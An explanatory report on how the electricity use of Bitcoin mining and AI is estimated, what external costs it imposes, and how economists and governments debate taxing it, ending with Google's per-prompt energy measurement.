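# The energy use of AI and cryptocurrency: how it is measured, what it costs others and how it is governed

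## Why is the electricity used by AI and cryptocurrency treated as a cost to others?

Artificial intelligence (AI) and cryptocurrency mining use large and growing amounts of electricity. Both rely on buildings full of computers that run day and night, and most of these buildings share power plants and wires with homes, hospitals and factories. Although the operators pay for their electricity, economists and governments treat part of its cost as a cost to others, because generating and delivering it affects many people who neither own the computers nor use what they produce.

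### Power, energy and data centres

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a one-kilowatt heater that runs for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour. For whole industries, power is usually given in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts, and energy in terawatt-hours (TWh), or billions of kilowatt-hours. Over a year of 8,760 hours, a constant draw of one gigawatt uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh.

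A data centre is a building of servers with its cooling and power equipment. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 TWh in 2025. A preliminary Cambridge estimate, reported in The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*, is that Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, was using about 190 TWh a year as of December 2025. These totals are equivalent to steady draws of roughly 55 and 22 gigawatts. Adding them together may count some electricity twice, because some data-centre totals include cryptocurrency mines and others don't. The US total in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026), for example, includes 121 mines. Data centres also do a lot of work unrelated to AI.

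Some of the electricity a data centre uses goes to cooling and other overheads rather than computing. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, each kilowatt-hour used for computing requires another 0.2 kilowatt-hours for overheads. To estimate a site's yearly consumption, Muller multiplies the power of its computing equipment by its PUE, by 8,760 hours and by a load factor, the fraction of capacity in use, which he sets at 55%. A site with 100 megawatts of equipment and a PUE of 1.2 would use about 0.58 TWh a year. At full capacity it would use 1.05 TWh, so a figure in megawatts is a poor guide to energy use without the load factor.

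AI uses electricity at two stages, training a model and then running it. Training is a large job in which software works through a great deal of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output is good enough. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference, and it continues for as long as people use the model. The electricity inference takes depends on how many requests people make and how much computation each one needs.

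### How proof of work operates

Bitcoin has no bank or company to keep its accounts. Transactions are added to its shared ledger, the blockchain, in blocks, and a contest called proof of work decides who adds the next one. Each contestant, or miner, takes a batch of pending transactions, attaches an arbitrary number (a nonce) and runs them through a hash function, a formula whose output nobody can predict without computing it. If the output falls below a certain threshold, the miner wins; otherwise, the miner changes the nonce and guesses again. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026), the network made between 840 and 1,600 quintillion guesses a second in March 2026. Bitcoin's rules set the threshold so that somebody succeeds about every ten minutes, so at 1,000 quintillion guesses a second, each block takes about 600,000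 quintillion guesses. If miners doubled the number of machines, blocks would arrive about every five minutes until the software tightened the threshold so that a success took twice as many guesses. The network would then use twice the electricity but add blocks no faster than before. Miners accept the expense because the winner of each block receives 3.125 new bitcoin, worth about $222,000 at the price of 5 March 2026, plus any fees that users attach to their transactions. The award of new coins halves roughly every four years.

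The expense of mining is meant to make it hard to block payments or rewrite the ledger. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), a free-market think tank, points out that because nobody can know which miner will win next, a government has no single party it could threaten into blocking a payment. Anyone who wanted to rewrite the ledger would have to out-guess the rest of the network and pay for the machines and power to do it.

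Bitcoin's electricity use depends largely on the value of the mining reward, so making the machines more efficient doesn't necessarily reduce it. If a new machine guesses twice as fast on the same power, the network makes guessing harder, and the advantage lasts only until rivals buy the machine too. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of December 2017, when a rising bitcoin price drew in more miners, difficulty went up, and the network's power consumption rose even as individual machines became more efficient. By contrast, if engineers halve the power an AI model needs, the same answers use half the energy, though people may then ask for more of them.

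### What an externality is

Helbling (2010) notes in *What Are Externalities?* that decisions to produce, consume or invest often affect people outside the transaction. Economists call these effects externalities when they are large, and they can be benefits or costs.

The idea of a negative externality, a cost imposed on others without compensation, goes back to the English economist Arthur Pigou, although he did not use the term. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), he described a case in which person A provides a paid service to person B, harms other people in the process and cannot be made to compensate them. Because A's profit does not reflect this harm, A produces more than is best for society. Factory smoke is the standard example.

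Pigou's remedy was a tax equal to the damage. In a hypothetical case, an operator buys a megawatt-hour for $100 and earns $130 with it, while the power plant's pollution does $50 of harm to people downwind. The operator gains $30, but society as a whole loses $20. A $50 tax raises the operator's cost to $150, so running the computation would now lose money. A second operator who can earn $200 from the same megawatt-hour will pay the tax and continue, and should, because the earnings exceed the full cost, including the pollution. The government doesn't have to judge what either operator is computing, but it does have to know the size of the damage. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) acknowledges that the damage from one more unit of a harmful activity is often hard to estimate.

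### The candidate costs

Four external costs come up again and again in the debate over computing and electricity.

The first is climate damage. Power plants that burn coal or gas emit carbon dioxide, and much of the harm comes many years later, so future generations bear it, as Muller notes.

Power plants that burn fossil fuels also cause air pollution, which harms people sooner than climate change does. They emit sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which form fine particles that raise the risk of early death when inhaled. A plant may be far from the data centre it serves, and the pollutants often travel long distances, so people far from the data centre may breathe them. Some operators also generate power on site. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) describes a pollution hotspot that extended across state lines.

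A large new customer can raise or lower other customers' bills. A utility that expects such a customer may build plants and lines for it. If the customer then uses less electricity than forecast, the utility can, with the regulator's approval, recover the money from its other customers, so a household's bill can rise even if its consumption stays the same. The IEA argues that where a system has spare capacity, a large, steady customer can lower bills by spreading the fixed costs over more sales.

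When a new buyer simply bids up the market price of power, other buyers lose and sellers gain by the same amount, and most economists do not count this as the kind of market failure Pigou's tax is meant to correct. They would count a new power line that one customer needed and others paid for. Faivre and Cen do not make this distinction when they treat rising electricity prices near data centres as strongly suggestive of an externality, and their argument is more convincing for the power line than for the market price.

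The last possible cost to others is strain on the grid. Grid operators must match supply to demand at every moment, and the IEA reports that the load of servers in AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second. Batteries can smooth these swings. White House economists (2023) warned that cryptocurrency mining can strain equipment, interrupt service and create safety hazards, citing the experience of Chelan County in Washington State. But miners can stop their machines at short notice and leave power for others when it is scarce, which AIER counts as a public benefit. The Congressional Research Service reports that miners in Texas can be paid for doing this, which annoys critics because other customers pay high prices in the same hours.

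### Chronic harm

Most of these harms are continuous, affect many people at once and are not caused by any single event. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand*, describe data centres as large, near-continuous demands on the power system. A sudden harm, by contrast, such as an explosion at a battery storage site, has a date, a place and identifiable victims, so investigators can work out what went wrong and the injured can sue.

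When a data centre adds to the load on a distant coal plant, the plant burns more coal all year. Fine particles over a city of several million people increase by an amount nobody would notice, and each resident's risk of dying early rises very slightly. Across the whole city, some people die sooner than they would have, but no doctor can tell which ones. Muller finds that even very small changes in particle levels do significant damage in places as populous as Los Angeles or Boston, because so many people breathe the air. The data centre is only one of the thousands of customers the plant supplies.

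Incident reporting and liability law, two common tools of technology regulation, work badly on this kind of harm. Incident-reporting schemes require a company to notify an authority when something goes wrong, but here the machines are all working as their owners intended. Liability law requires a claimant to connect a particular injury with a particular defendant. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) summarises, and then disputes, the view most economists had taken from Pigou, that the owner of a smoky factory should be liable for the damage to the neighbours. Even that view depends on the factory and its neighbours being able to find each other in court. Helbling describes a private bargain as an alternative to government action, in which a landowner pays a polluter to emit less and both benefit, but this also requires the parties to find each other. Millions of city residents who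 have never heard of a data centre cannot negotiate with its owner, nor can people not yet born.

The fit is better in some cases than in others. On-site gas turbines have an owner, an address and neighbours, so ordinary permit and nuisance law can apply to them. Strain on the grid can cause a blackout, which is clearly an incident. But for pollution from the grid as a whole, a regulator has to rely on estimates of how much electricity a site uses, what generated it, and how much harm an average unit does.

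### The objection that operators already pay

In 2023 the Biden administration proposed a tax on cryptocurrency miners equal to 30% of their electricity costs. The White House argued that mining firms did not pay for the pollution, higher energy prices and climate damage they imposed on others. It also said that mining in the United States used about as much electricity as all the country's home computers, or all its residential lighting.

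One objection to that comparison is that nobody proposes a special tax on residential lighting, and miners and AI companies also pay for every kilowatt-hour they use. Utilities don't judge whether an outdoor hot tub is a worthy use of power before supplying it, and it is hard to see why computing should be treated differently. AIER's reply to the proposal makes the economic argument that the environmental damage comes from generating electricity, whatever the customer does with it, so any tax should fall only on generation that pollutes. A tax on one use moves electricity to other uses, charges a miner using hydropower as much as one using coal, and may drive the industry to countries with dirtier grids.

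The price that AI and cryptocurrency companies pay for electricity covers fuel, equipment, wages and a return for investors, but it often leaves out the harm caused by power plant emissions. Muller estimates that the electricity used by American data centres, including cryptocurrency mines, caused an average of $101 of damage per megawatt-hour in 2025, against an average commercial price of $134. The estimate depends heavily on the value he places on a tonne of carbon dioxide. A lower official value, which he also tries, would cut total damage by more than half but leave it well above zero. The standard price also does not always recover the cost of plants and lines built for one very large customer.

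A tax on mining alone is still not the ideal policy for pollution. AIER is right that a kilowatt-hour from the same grid at the same moment does the same damage whether it powers a hot tub or a server. Its claim that miners often use power that would otherwise be wasted is weaker as a general defence. The White House noted that when miners buy hydropower, less is left for other customers, who then rely more on dirtier sources. The strongest reason to treat computing separately is shared grid costs, because few other customers are as big or arrive as fast. Miners can also leave quickly, and a utility may be left with equipment it built for them that nobody else needs.

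The benefits of Bitcoin and AI do not change the external cost of their electricity, though people on both sides bring those benefits into the argument. The White House supported its tax partly by saying that the broader social benefits of digital assets had yet to materialise. AIER answered that Bitcoin is particularly valuable to people living under authoritarian governments. Muller calculates that if AI raises American output by 0.5%, the damage from its electricity equals 2.4% of the gain. Such comparisons matter to a government deciding whether to ban or subsidise an industry, but the people who breathe the particles are mostly not the ones who benefit. An AI service that cures diseases and one that writes spam do the same damage per kilowatt-hour if they run on the same power, so Pigou's tax would apply to both at the same rate.

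## How much electricity does Bitcoin mining use, and how can anyone know?

Nobody meters the Bitcoin network's electricity use. Anyone can join the network without registering, and few miners publish their power bills. Researchers therefore start with how much miners earn and roughly how many guesses they make, which anyone can work out from the blockchain. They then estimate electricity use from earnings by assuming a power price, or from guesses by assuming which machines miners own. The better estimates since mid-2024 range from about 138 to 200 TWh a year, partly because consumption grew and partly because the assumptions differ.

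### What miners can afford to spend

Bitcoin's rules aim for one block every ten minutes, or 52,560 blocks a year. Each block brings 3.125 new bitcoin, so miners receive 164,250 new coins a year. At a price of $63,000, those coins are worth about $10.3 billion. If miners spent all of it on electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, they could buy 207 TWh a year. Miners also collect fees from users. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) puts these at 0.61% of the new coins over two weeks of November 2026. Fees at that rate would raise the most they could buy to 208 TWh.

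This calculation doesn't include the machines' efficiency, so more efficient machines don't lower the ceiling. Miners can use the money they save on power to run more machines. Cheaper machines could even bring electricity use closer to the ceiling, because miners would have more of their revenue left for power.

The ceiling rises and falls in exact proportion to the bitcoin price. The price peaked above $126,000 in October 2025, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Bitcoin Drops to $56,085, a Two-Year Low, in Worst Month Since 2022* (2026). It fell to about $40,900 on 5 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Falls to $40,906.74, On Course for Worst Week* (2026). The power price matters just as much. Miners reported a median of 4.5 cents in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), a survey by a research group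 at the University of Cambridge's business school, so the table also shows the ceiling at that price.

| Bitcoin price | Date | Ceiling at 5 cents per kWh | Ceiling at 4.5 cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| $126,000 | October 2025 peak | 414 TWh | 460 TWh |
| $81,287 | 29 October 2026 | 267 TWh | 297 TWh |
| $63,000 | Example above | 207 TWh | 230 TWh |
| $40,907 | 5 December 2026 low | 134 TWh | 149 TWh |

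A halving cuts the ceiling in half unless the price doubles. The next is due at block 1,050,000, in about April 2028 if blocks take ten minutes each. Bitcoin closed at about $63,844 on the day of the last halving, 19 April 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. At that price, and with electricity at 5 cents per kWh, the ceiling fell from roughly 420 TWh a year to 210 TWh.

Actual use didn't fall when the ceiling did. Two months later the network was using about 138 TWh a year, up from a year before. The old ceiling had been so far above actual use that miners could lose half their new coins and still pay for their power. Such gaps arise because miners have costs besides electricity, and because the bitcoin price can double in the months it takes to order, ship and install machines.

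Miners can also exceed the ceiling for a while. A firm can keep mining past the point where the formula implies a loss if its power is cheaper than the formula assumes, or if it is willing to lose money in the hope of a recovery. The ceiling limits what miners can sustain at a given power price, so it works best as a check on claims about the long run.

### Counting guesses and guessing machines

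The other starting point is the hashrate, the number of guesses the network makes each second. It is calculated from a published number called difficulty, which sets how rare a winning guess is. Finding a block takes an average of about 4.3 billion guesses for each unit of difficulty. BTC Mining Markets recorded a difficulty of 145.09 trillion on 27 November 2026, or about 623,000 quintillion guesses per block. Spread over ten minutes, that is 1,038.6 quintillion guesses a second, or 1,038.6 exahashes per second (EH/s).

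Blocks arrive at random, so short-run figures are noisy. A day should bring 144 blocks, but chance typically moves the count by about 12 either way, so a hashrate estimate based on one day can easily be off by 8%. The Taiwanese news report *比特幣挖礦難度上調7.61% 全網算力年減8%、礦工收益壓力擴大* (品傳媒, 2026) describes a gap of more than 98 minutes between blocks on 26 November, during a fortnight when blocks were on average arriving faster than planned. Over the 2,016 blocks between difficulty adjustments, the typical error falls to about 2%.

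The number of guesses is fairly well known, but the electricity used for each guess is hard to determine because it depends on the machine. The Congressional Research Service quotes a comparison in which the same hashrate, 14 trillion guesses a second, could come from one Antminer S9, a purpose-built mining machine drawing 1,372 watts, or from more than half a million PlayStation 3 consoles drawing 40 megawatts.

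Engineers measure a machine's efficiency in joules per terahash (J/TH), the energy it needs for a trillion guesses, so a lower figure is better. The table below combines the late-November hashrate with the specifications of five machines, taken from the Congressional Research Service and Belov's *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (2026). The last column uses the revenue Belov reports for 6 December 2026, a record low of $19.04 a day for each petahash (a thousand terahashes) per second.

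| Machine | J/TH | Yearly use if all miners ran it, before cooling | Highest power price it can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antminer S9 | 98 | 892 TWh | 0.8 cents per kWh |
| Whatsminer M50S | 26 | 237 TWh | 3.1 cents per kWh |
| Antminer S19K Pro | 23 | 209 TWh | 3.4 cents per kWh |
| Antminer S19 XP Hyd | 20.8 | 189 TWh | 3.8 cents per kWh |
| Antminer S21 XP | 13.5 | 123 TWh | 5.9 cents per kWh |

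The network runs a mix of machines, so estimating its electricity use requires an average efficiency. Cambridge's preliminary figure for December 2025, 190 TWh a year, is equivalent to a constant 21.7 gigawatts. With the hashrate then a little above 1,000 EH/s, that implies an average of 20 to 22 J/TH. At 20 J/TH, the 868 EH/s that miners supplied in late July 2026 would have drawn 17.4 gigawatts, or 152 TWh a year. The 1,038.6 EH/s of late November would need 20.8 gigawatts, or 182 TWh a year. If the 20 J/TH leaves out cooling and other overheads, adding 10% for them brings the November figure to 200 TWh.

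The 182 TWh estimate exceeds the revenue ceiling. At the revenue of 6 December, and with the hashrate unchanged, miners could buy only 144 TWh at 5 cents per kWh. A fleet averaging 20 J/TH breaks even at about 4 cents, so miners who pay 5 cents must own more efficient machines, lose money or switch off. Belov calculates that an S19K Pro at 5 cents earns $2.28 a day and uses $3.31 of electricity. In early December, blocks were arriving slowly enough to imply a 6.59% cut in difficulty at the next adjustment, so some owners had probably switched off already. The 182 TWh is therefore better treated as the annual rate before the crash than as a forecast of the following year's use.

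### The Cambridge index

The best-known continuously updated estimate is the Cambridge Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, the index uses miners' revenue to infer which machines they could be running and the hashrate to estimate how much electricity those machines consume.

The researchers keep a list of more than 100 models of mining machine. Each day they divide miners' revenue per terahash by the price of a joule of electricity, which they fix at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour everywhere and in every year. This gives a threshold in joules per terahash (J/TH), and they drop any machine that needs more energy from the day's list because it would lose money. At the revenue of 6 December 2026, the threshold would be 15.9 J/TH, and only the S21 XP of the five machines in the table would stay on the list. Because miners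 don't switch off after one bad day, the researchers average the threshold over 14 days. If no machine passes, they keep the last set that did.

From the surviving machines they build three estimates:

- The floor assumes that every miner runs the most efficient model, with a PUE of 1.01, meaning almost no overhead.
- The ceiling assumes that every miner runs the least efficient model that still pays for its power, with a PUE of 1.20.
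- The best guess uses a weighted mixture of the profitable models, with a PUE of 1.10. A model counts fully in its first year, and its weight then drops by a fifth each year until it reaches zero after five. The clock starts two months after release, to allow for shipping and installation.

A real network couldn't match either the floor or the ceiling. New machines are often scarce, so miners can't all own the best one, and they have no reason to all own the worst. The Cambridge ceiling can exceed what miners could afford at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, because the profitability test leaves out cooling and the ceiling then adds 20% for it.

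The blockchain holds one clue to which machines miners actually use. The data firm Coin Metrics estimated the share of two older models, the Antminer S7 and S9, from patterns in the nonces recorded in blocks. The Cambridge researchers used those estimates for a while, then dropped them because they probably overstated how many of the machines were still running by then.

The best guess depends heavily on the assumed electricity price of 5 cents per kWh. A miner paying 3 cents can profitably run an old machine that the model excludes, so the index could be too low in a slump. If December's revenue lasted long enough to bring the averaged threshold down to 15.9 J/TH, the best guess could be no higher than 159 TWh with the late-November hashrate, even if many older machines were still running on cheap hydropower.

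### Why the figure for 2021 fell from 104 to 89 TWh

In a boom, by contrast, the index overestimated electricity use. Until August 2023, its best guess assumed that every profitable model less than five years old supplied an equal share of the hashrate. Mining was so lucrative in 2021 that old, inefficient models passed the profitability test and were given the same share as the newest ones.

A hypothetical example with two models shows how much the weighting matters. A new model uses 30 J/TH, and one in its fifth year uses 90 J/TH. The average is 60 J/TH with equal weights but 40 J/TH with the revised method's weights of 1 and 0.2, which cuts estimated electricity use by a third at the same hashrate.

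Neumueller (2023), in *Bitcoin electricity consumption*, explained why the equal shares were implausible. An Antminer S9 from 2016 made 11.5 trillion guesses a second and an S19 XP from 2022 made 140 trillion, so equal shares of hashrate would require about a dozen S9s for every S19 XP. For December 2017, the old method implied that most of the world's mining machines were models from 2013 and 2014. China's ban on mining in 2021 also left operators short of buildings with power, and some were keeping brand-new machines in warehouses, so they were unlikely to be giving space to old ones.

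Neumueller checked the suspicion against two sets of records. Between March 2022 and March 2023 the network's hashrate grew by 131 EH/s. He used the weight of mining equipment in US import records, scaled up by the US share of world mining, to estimate that new machines had added 147 EH/s, enough to account for all the growth. Sales by Canaan, one of the three big manufacturers, also supported the suspicion. About 45% of the hashrate it sold from 2017 to 2021 came from a model less than a year old at the end of that period. The old method assigned machines that young 12% of the network, and the revised one assigns them 21%.

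The new weights cut the average energy use for 2021 from 74.2 to 63.6 joules per terahash and the electricity estimate from 104.0 to 89.0 TWh. The estimate for 2022 fell from 105.3 to 95.5 TWh. Estimates for years before 2021 barely changed, because machines had improved so fast that old ones soon became unprofitable and dropped out anyway.

Canaan makes less than a fifth of the world's mining machines, and its sales records don't show when buyers started using a machine or discarded it. Even so, the two checks agree, so the correction was probably in the right direction. It may have been too small, because Canaan's figures suggest that the revised method still underestimates the share of new machines. The correction also shows how far off a careful estimate can be when researchers know the hashrate but not which machines are producing it.

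### Starting from revenue instead

Digiconomist, a site run by the economist Alex de Vries, publishes a rival index that starts from miners' revenue. De Vries assumes that miners spend some share of their revenue on electricity and divides that amount by a power price. This method doesn't need a list of machines, so it avoids the problem Cambridge had in 2021.

The weakness of this method is that its estimates follow the bitcoin price immediately. Suppose miners spend 60% of their revenue on electricity at 5 cents per kWh. At $63,000 a bitcoin, the method gives 124 TWh, which is reasonable. At the October 2025 price peak it gives 248 TWh, though miners could not have bought and installed enough machines in time to use that much. At the price low of 5 December 2026 it gives 81 TWh, far less than the network would use at its late-November hashrate even if every miner owned an S21 XP. An index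 built this way therefore has to respond to prices gradually, at a rate its author chooses.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance lists the Digiconomist figure at 204 TWh in an undated comparison with other estimates. The same list shows that careful estimates published at almost the same time can differ considerably. CoinShares, an investment firm, put Bitcoin's use at 89.0 TWh in January 2022, and a paper by de Vries and colleagues put it at 117.3 TWh a month later. For a current figure, an estimate based on the hashrate is more trustworthy, because miners' guesses use electricity regardless of Bitcoin's price that week.

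### Asking the miners

A survey can replace assumptions about which machines miners use with data from the miners themselves. For its 2025 report, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 49 mining firms, which operated in 23 countries and together supplied about 48% of the network's hashrate. It estimated an average efficiency of 28.2 J/TH in June 2024 and electricity use of 138 TWh a year, about 0.54% of the world's consumption. Efficiency had improved by 24% in a year, but electricity use had still risen by 17% because the hashrate had grown by around half.

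The report also gives 61.8 EH/s as 11.1% of the hashrate at the time, so the total was about 557 EH/s. At 28.2 J/TH, that hashrate would use the full 138 TWh in a year, leaving nothing for cooling. Unless the 28.2 J/TH already includes cooling, adding 10% for it would raise the total to about 151 TWh.

The United States accounted for 75.4% of the mining activity that firms in the sample reported. The researchers acknowledge that this overstates the American share and understates others, such as Russia's. An industry group, the Bitcoin Mining Council, helped them find participants, and 41% of the firms were listed on stock exchanges. Such firms may well own newer machines than private operators in Siberia.

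This bias has a limited effect on the electricity total, because the hashrate comes from the blockchain and only the efficiency figure depends on who answers. If the firms that took part averaged 28.2 J/TH and everyone else averaged 35, the total would be 155 TWh instead of 138. The efficiency figure was also close to the one in the researchers' own index, which gives some support to both. Estimates that depend on where the mining happens, including the mix of power sources, are much less reliable.

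In 2026 Alexander Neumueller, who leads this work, presented early results from a second edition. The main estimate was 190 TWh for December 2025, up 38% in 18 months. The Energy Mag reported that the new survey covers a little more than half of the hashrate and has better coverage of places such as Ethiopia. This makes the new figure more reliable but slightly weakens the comparison with 2024, since some of the change may come from who took part. Neumueller expected to publish the full report later in 2026, but it doesn't appear to have come out by early December.

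### How much of it is in the United States?

The Congressional Research Service describes two independent estimates that the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) made in 2024 of the electricity used by American mining. For the top-down estimate, the EIA took Cambridge's lower and upper bounds for worldwide electricity use and assumed that 38% of mining was in the United States. This gave a range of 25 to 91 TWh for 2023, or 0.6% to 2.3% of the country's electricity demand.

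For its bottom-up estimate, the agency identified 137 mining facilities and found the maximum power draw of 101 of them, which totaled 10.3 gigawatts. Assuming that those 101 ran at 80% of that maximum on average, it estimated that they used about 70 TWh a year.

The facility count is the more informative of the two, because a range of 25 to 91 TWh is too wide to rule out much. But at 60% utilisation instead of 80%, the same sites would use 54 TWh, and the total leaves out 36 facilities. Still, 70 TWh would have been nearly 60% of the roughly 118 TWh that Cambridge's survey implies for the world in mid-2023. That suggests the 38% share, from December 2021, was out of date, although the survey's 75% is surely too high. The agency tried to resolve the uncertainty with a mandatory survey of miners but withdrew it after a legal challenge.

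The Department of Energy estimated that mining in the United States used about 25 to 100 TWh of electricity in 2024. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, gives the department's central estimate as around 50 TWh, or 1.2% of US electricity, and attributes the uncertainty to the lack of reporting requirements.

The department also projected that American mining would use 60 to 480 TWh in 2028, depending on whether the bitcoin price doubled or quintupled from 2024 and on how efficient machines became. The top of that range can be tested against the revenue ceiling. Five times the April 2024 price is about $319,000. At that price, miners worldwide could afford about 524 TWh after the 2028 halving if electricity cost 5 cents per kWh, and American miners would have to use more than nine-tenths of it to reach 480 TWh. With bitcoin now well below its 2024 price, even a doubling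 from that level looks unlikely.

### Other proof-of-work coins

Much less is known about other coins that use proof of work. The Congressional Research Service finds fewer studies of them, and these estimate power needs well below Bitcoin's. Ethereum, once the largest of these coins, stopped using proof of work in 2022, and some of its miners moved their equipment to smaller coins. Cambridge's survey is little help here because the firms surveyed devoted 98% of their power capacity to Bitcoin.

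The revenue ceiling can still be calculated for any of these coins. Dogecoin miners receive about 5.3 billion new coins a year. At an illustrative price of 10 cents a coin, those would buy at most about 10.5 TWh of electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A coin's total market value is a poor guide to its electricity use, because miners receive only the new coins and the fees.

### The dispute over energy per transaction

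Critics of Bitcoin often divide its electricity use by the number of transactions it handles. If each block holds 3,000 transactions, the network processes about 158 million a year. At 190 TWh a year, that comes to roughly 1,200 kilowatt-hours per transaction, more than an American household uses in a month.

Dividing Bitcoin's electricity use by its number of transactions gives a correct average, but it is easy to misread as the electricity that one more payment would use. Miners make their guesses using a short summary of the block, which is the same size whether the block holds one transaction or thousands, so adding a payment to a block that has room for it takes almost no extra electricity. If blocks held 6,000 transactions instead of 3,000, the network would use as much power as before, but the average per transaction would halve.

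A payment affects electricity use indirectly, through its fee. In the second half of November 2026, fees came to about 0.019 bitcoin per block. At the bitcoin price of 27 November and 3,000 transactions per block, that is about 38 cents per transaction. This buys less than 8 kilowatt-hours, so one more payment adds at most about that much to the electricity miners can afford, far less than the average of 1,200 kilowatt-hours per transaction.

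The average per transaction is still useful for working out what society spends on Bitcoin as a payment system. Every payment relies on the security that new coins pay for, so that calculation should include all the electricity used in mining. Defenders reply that the same electricity also protects the savings of people who never move their coins, and that one transaction on the blockchain can settle many payments made elsewhere. Measurement cannot determine how much of the electricity to assign to payments, because that depends on what one thinks Bitcoin is for.

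The average is misleading as a basis for forecasts. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2018 study that found that if Bitcoin came to replace other cashless payments, its emissions could warm the planet by 2°C within 30 years. Critics objected that the scenarios included unprofitable machines and ignored changes in how power plants generate electricity. The way mining works suggests a further problem, because electricity use follows the value of the reward and has no fixed link to the number of payments.

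The same reasoning leads some people to expect Bitcoin's electricity consumption to shrink as halvings reduce the supply of new coins. If miners earned only November's fees, at $63,000 a bitcoin, they could afford little more than 1 TWh a year. But a network that cost so little to run would also be much cheaper to attack, so its supporters have to hope that fees rise, which would bring back some of the electricity use.

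### The 2026 slump and the move into AI

Bitcoin mining shrank in 2026 without any government forcing it to. Mining difficulty fell 20%, from a record 155.97 trillion on 29 October 2025 to 124.93 trillion in mid-June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) puts the hashrate at about 868 EH/s in late July and attributes the decline to the falling bitcoin price, higher energy prices, the 2024 halving and companies finding other uses for their sites. It cites a CoinShares estimate that 15% to 20% of the world's mining machines were already running at a loss in March.

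The hashrate then recovered to a 30-day average of close to 1,100 EH/s by late October, about 13% above July's, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026). In late November it was still about 8% lower than a year before, the first annual fall since China's ban, according to the analytics firm Glassnode, as reported by 品傳媒. By 7 December Bitcoin's price had fallen by a quarter in five days, according to ABC News' *Why is bitcoin plunging?* (2026), and miners had not had time to respond in full.

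Electricity use should fall by a larger percentage than the hashrate in a slump like this, because owners first switch off the machines that use the most power per guess. An 8% fall in hashrate could easily mean a fall of 10% or more in electricity use, but no published measurement confirms this.

Some of the power that miners gave up has gone to AI. The large American mining companies Hut 8, Core Scientific and TeraWulf have signed contracts worth billions of dollars to host AI computing, and ChinaTechNews.com puts Hut 8's alone at $26.6 billion. But only about 10% of the miners in Cambridge's second survey had allocated any power to AI or similar computing, The Energy Mag reported. Among the rest, more than 40% were definitely exploring such a move and a tenth had no interest in one. Neumueller cautioned that firms exploring AI have not yet committed to building anything.

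That 10% is a share of firms. The share of electricity that has moved to AI could be larger, because the firms with the biggest contracts are also among the biggest users of power. It could also be smaller, because a firm that has set aside a single building counts the same as one that has converted everything. Conversion is slow and expensive. Mining machines can sit in a simple shed and stop when power prices rise, while AI servers need better cooling, fast data connections and a power supply that rarely fails. Miners named the capital cost as the largest obstacle.

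A mining company that pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for power but could earn much more per kilowatt-hour by hosting AI servers gives up that income whenever it mines, even if it never converts. If mining had to earn the equivalent of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour to be worth continuing, the ceiling on Bitcoin's electricity use at $63,000 a bitcoin would be 129 TWh instead of 207. But a mine that becomes an AI site keeps drawing power, probably for more hours of the year, so a fall in Bitcoin's total can overstate how much electricity becomes available to everyone else.

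## How much electricity does one AI task use?

A short written answer from a large chatbot uses about 0.3 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, roughly what a 100-watt television uses in eleven seconds. A coding agent's task may use several hundred times as much, though that figure comes from the usage logs of very few people. AI tasks have no standard size, unlike the guesses Bitcoin miners make, which are all of the same kind. The companies that run the best-known AI services could measure how much electricity tasks use, but they have published very little.

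### What counts as a task, and what an energy figure includes

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It processes the whole input first and then generates its output one token at a time, so generating an answer twice as long takes about twice as much computation.

Many disputes about AI's energy use come from the choice of functional unit, the piece of work an energy figure refers to. A "query" can be a request for a one-line joke, a question about a 10,000-token document, or a puzzle that a reasoning model answers after generating thousands of hidden tokens. Some people also call an hour of an agent's work a query.

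The other common source of disagreement is the measurement boundary, which is what an energy figure counts. The narrowest boundary covers only the specialised chips that run the model, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). A wider one adds the ordinary processors and memory in the same server, the idle machines kept ready for jumps in demand, and the cooling. As a result, two correctly calculated figures for "one query" can differ by a factor of ten.

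### Google's measurement

In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) used power readings that no outside researcher has, taken from the machines that run Google's Gemini assistant. They listed every model behind the app, including the small ones that sort and rank prompts, then divided the total electricity those machines used over a day or longer by the number of prompts. For May 2025, this gave 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt.

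| Component | Wh per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Idle machines held in reserve | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.24 |

The researchers also give a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh, which counts only the active chips in the 10% of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt. Across all of Google's sites, the chips used 0.14 Wh. Choosing the most efficient sites therefore accounts for 0.04 Wh of the difference from the full figure of 0.24 Wh, and leaving out other equipment accounts for the remaining 0.10 Wh. Even the full figure excludes the energy used by the internet connection, the user's device and training.

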